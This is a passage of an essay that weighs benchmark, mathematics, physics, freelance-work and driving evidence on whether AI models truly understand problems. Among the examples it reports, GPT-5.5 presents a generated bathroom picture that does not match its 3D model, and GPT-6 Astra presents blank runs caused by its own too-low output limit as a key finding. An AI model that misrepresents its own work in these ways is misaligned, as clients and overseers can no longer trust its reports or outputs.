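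Lampinen and colleagues also tested models on a classic problem from psychology. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and you must choose which to turn over to check the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, because only a D paired with something other than a 3 would break the rule. Most people get this wrong, but they do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, although the logic is the same. The researchers found that models also did better with realistic rules.

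The comparison counters the sceptical argument that a system which really understood a problem would never let the problem's content interfere with its logic, because most people would fail that test. It also makes the car wash result look less strange, since roughly 2,850 of Opper's 10,000 people chose walking, and presumably nearly all of them know how a car wash works.

But similar mistakes can have different causes. People make more of them when they are tired or in a hurry, and they can usually see the mistake when somebody explains it. Tiredness and haste don't explain why the models that failed ten times out of ten did so. The content effect also doesn't make the errors acceptable in practice. An assistant that recommends leaving the car at home is unhelpful even if some people would have said the same.

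### Failures that disappear with the next model

Newer models no longer make many of these mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 got the car wash question wrong in all ten tries, and its successor, Opus 4.6, got it right in all ten. On BrainBench, GPT-4o scored 39.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 70.7%. Even on Wu and colleagues' much harder questions, the score rose from 44.5% with Opus 4.6 to 54.8% with Opus 4.7. Gary Marcus and other critics have often presented such mistakes as signs of a basic limit of neural networks, but such a limit should also apply to the newer models, which are still neural networks.

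The sceptics can reply that developers fix each famous example but leave the underlying weakness, and that somebody soon finds a new question that shows it. Wu and colleagues' low scores from July 2026 seem to support this. But they revised their questions until a strong model failed them and kept the ones that worked, a method that will find failures as long as models make any mistakes. They say themselves that the result doesn't estimate how often such failures occur in everyday use.

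New questions give a fairer picture. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, contains 544 elementary prompts, some with pictures. The researchers too looked for failures, keeping a question only if at least one of five models available that spring had got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote three variants of each question they kept. By November, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on the first attempt.

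The paper stresses reliability. When a model had to get all four versions of a question right, the average for those five models fell to 85.8%. The best of them reached 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra. Random errors would account for much of this drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four versions right with probability 0.97⁴, or about 89%. The five models also got at least one version right in every group, so they could answer every type of question at least some of the time. We would expect this pattern from occasional slips rather than from a missing concept, though the distinction matters little to someone who needs the right answer every time.

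Most of the remaining errors are visual. Across all 18 models in the study, 73% of the wrong answers were on visual tasks, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Longer reasoning helped much less with these tasks than with text. The exam shows that current models rarely fail elementary questions in general, but only 16 of its 544 prompts test common sense about the physical world, so it provides little evidence about unusual everyday situations.

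The tests with pairs of questions come closer to that, because they check whether a model changes its answer when the facts change. Nine of the ten models that Li and colleagues tested were worse than people at distinguishing between the paired questions, and the tenth was about equal. The gap is now small for the best models and consists mainly of assuming obstacles that aren't there. It would be hard to infer a permanent limit of neural networks from this gap, but a model could still make mistakes such as recommending that someone drive to the car wash for a gift card.

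## What performance on real work shows

In the same year that chatbots became famous for advising people to walk rather than drive to the car wash, AI systems also solved mathematical problems that had been unsolved for decades. New mathematics and paid work are a useful check on test scores because a model can't get the answers from a leaked test or guess them from badly written multiple-choice options.

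### New proofs

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of 10,000 AI agents had solved one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. The problem is whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents found a flow that doesn't, because its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Quanta Magazine reports that a computer verified every step of the proof in the programming language Lean.

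No training text contained this result, so the agents can't have looked it up. Counting words or symbols wouldn't have produced it either, because a proof depends on the order of its symbols. For whole numbers, ∀x ∃y (y > x) is true, since every number has a larger one. Rearranging it as ∃y ∀x (y > x) makes it false, since no number is larger than all numbers. A proof that confused the two would fail the check.

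Other results needed far less computing than the ten thousand agents, whose number might suggest trial and error on a huge scale. In October OpenAI published results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given a model. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, each took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average. The model completely solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Trial and error works best when a single counterexample can settle a question, and only 78 of the results were counterexamples.

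The most famous open problems are being solved too. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. People contributed a lot to some recent results. For example, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November while working with internal Claude models. In such cases, it may make more sense to ask what the person and the model understand together.

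Much of the models' early help with the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős fits the sceptical view that they only recombine what people have written. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* discusses this work, in which models often found that somebody had already published a solution. By May 2026 an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture itself, though with known tools. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's work on mathematics, says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that it "did not invent something fundamentally new".

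But mathematicians also work largely by recombining what they know. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recalls the common wisdom that each mathematician has a few tricks and applies them again and again. He found one of his own tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, he writes, "could not be farther apart". Finding a new use for a known trick requires working out that it fits, which is a good part of what we mean by understanding a problem.

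The proofs are much less informative about grounding. Lean checks only whether each step follows from earlier ones, so the Navier–Stokes proof would be just as valid if the agents had no way to connect "fluid" with water. People had also decided beforehand which problems were worth solving.

### Unpublished physics

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, tested released models on 50 calculations in theoretical physics whose answers were, to the best of their knowledge, not public. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers graded numerical answers that are hard to guess. These are the numbers of problems that five models solved, with and without web search:

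| | With web search | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Each model tried the whole set once under each condition, so small differences may be due to chance. Many problems depend on formulas from specialised papers, so the good results without web search suggest that the models had memorised much of the literature.

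But memory alone wasn't enough. One problem required adapting a published calculation about black holes from five-dimensional spacetime to four-dimensional spacetime. Even with web search, Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got it wrong. We would expect this mistake from a system that finds the nearest stored case and copies it. GPT-6 Astra solved the problem.

Some of the experts had used AI tools to work out their solutions, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that answers leaked. But the researchers at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions. Answers leaked from the experts would have contained the same mistakes.

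Grading only the final answer can also hide poor reasoning. A seriously mistaken argument is unlikely to produce the right value of an unguessable number, but a model could still skip a step that a physicist would want justified. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore graded the steps as well in *PHYRD*. Some of their problems change the conditions of a known result and require the model to work out what follows. Five models solved between 19% and 74% of these without reference material, and conceptual errors and missing arguments persisted even when the models had tools.

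Chandra and colleagues call their problems "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques extend a known result. They think current models lack physicists' "taste" in problems, because models asked to propose new ones focus on details that people find uninteresting. This is their impression from experience, and they couldn't measure it. Freelance and office work offer better evidence about whether models can tell what matters.

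### Working for a client

A client's instructions never include everything the client wants. One client asked for a 3D model of an existing engagement ring, but with a different cut of stone, and realistic pictures of it in rose and yellow gold. Few clients would think to add that the prongs holding the stone shouldn't look crude.

This job is part of the Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 240 projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Most came from freelancers, who had typically spent 11.5 hours on each. A model receives the client's brief and files. It passes if human judges find that its work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers considered using detailed checklists, but found that work could meet every point and still fall below professional standards.

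In October 2025 the best system had a pass rate of 2.5% on the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Part of the improvement up to mid-2026 came from better tools, such as a setup in which one agent did the work and another criticised it as a demanding client would.

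The models can't have looked up the finished work, because the researchers keep 230 of the projects private and none of the briefs can be found by searching the web. Word counts wouldn't help a model draw an accurate floor plan from a scanned map, photographs and measurements. It is harder to say whether a model that passes has grasped the client's purpose. A model that followed the conventions of good jewellery design would often produce an acceptable ring without considering the person who will wear it.

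Failures are also ambiguous, because a person can understand exactly what a client wants and still be unable to operate the design software. Some models probably fail for similar reasons, but one of GPT-5.5's failures is more revealing. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced a malformed 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that wasn't based on the 3D model, so the client couldn't use the picture to judge the design.

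### Telling what matters

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 of its own staff's tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). They did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on those that required judgement.

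In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who kept the purpose of the experiment in mind would have suspected the output limit first.

Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) found in November that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings, reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

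The Center for AI Safety found a similar weakness when it had a model judge the freelance projects. The automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.3%. The researchers think the automated judge accepted more because models are bad at operating professional software. For instance, the judge had to open the 3D model and inspect it to find out that the bathroom picture was fake.

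Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, so the remaining tasks were harder. Employees learn what their organisation cares about from months of meetings and corrections, so a model may fail for lack of information rather than ability. But missing information doesn't explain every failure. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style and still drew a chart too crowded to read easily. GPT-6 Astra had itself set the output limit in the pilot experiment, so it had the information it needed to find the mistake.

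These failures don't suggest that the models only look things up or count words, because a model that did only that couldn't have run the pilot experiment. The model that ran it lacked a sense of which result mattered and which was an accident of the setup, and a high average score doesn't show that newer models have acquired one.

### A car in a parking lot

*These Tech Workers Made ChatGPT Drive a Toyota Corolla* (Gault, 2026) describes a September 2026 trial in which three tech workers in the San Francisco area gave four general-purpose models control of a rented Toyota Corolla. The models received images from two cameras and controlled the steering, accelerator and brakes. Their instructions, which ran to fewer than 600 words, were to follow a U-shaped course between cones and park in a space marked with blue cones. A person kept a foot over the brake.

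Claude Fable 5.1, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol drove only a few metres. GPT-6 Astra completed the course, though only after a lot of troubleshooting. The team thinks it very unlikely that the companies had trained the models to drive a real car.

The written instructions alone didn't determine when to turn the wheel, so neither a table of texts nor a word count could have completed the course. GPT-6 Astra had to connect the phrase "between the cones" to what the cameras showed, and the camera images to the car's movement. This is more than GPT-3 did with "left" and "north" in a grid made of text, and it is the kind of contact with the world that a text-only system lacks, according to the grounding argument. But the trial doesn't refute that argument, since a model that accepts pictures isn't text-only. It also can't show whether the model experienced anything, and one slow course in a parking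 lot is little evidence of how the model would react if a child ran out between the cones.

### Reading people and situations

Developers can train models using programs that check proofs and numerical answers. One could object that success in subjects with checkable answers won't carry over to understanding people and situations, where no program can check the answer. A brilliant mathematician, for example, might have no idea why someone kept quiet about something.

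Abilities carry over unevenly. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that the model set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Programs can check much of the work in both subjects. The gap between the two scores is small, but GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect physics score and its mistake in the pilot experiment suggest a larger gap between calculation and judgement.

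However, models can improve at work even when no program can check the answer, so the objection is too strong if it means they can't. People must judge whether an advertisement makes viewers trust a tree-care company, and people judge all the results in the Remote Labor Index. The best score on that index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. Abilities may have carried over from subjects where programs can check answers, or developers may have trained models directly on the kind of work in the index. The scores don't show which explanation is right.

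The index is much weaker evidence about whether models can tell what people feel or want. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required human interaction, and they made sure that the brief and files contained enough information to do the job. A freelancer often has to notice that a client is unhappy, or ask what the client really wants, and the index doesn't test either skill.

EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test that comes somewhat closer. Eighteen models worked through simulated nine-hour days in which their responsibilities changed and they had to follow an organisation's rules without constant direction. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the others completed fewer than 20%. The best models can often manage a changing situation, then, but most still do it badly.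 A simulation's designers also have to decide in advance what counts as success, whereas a real colleague may want something she has never put into words.
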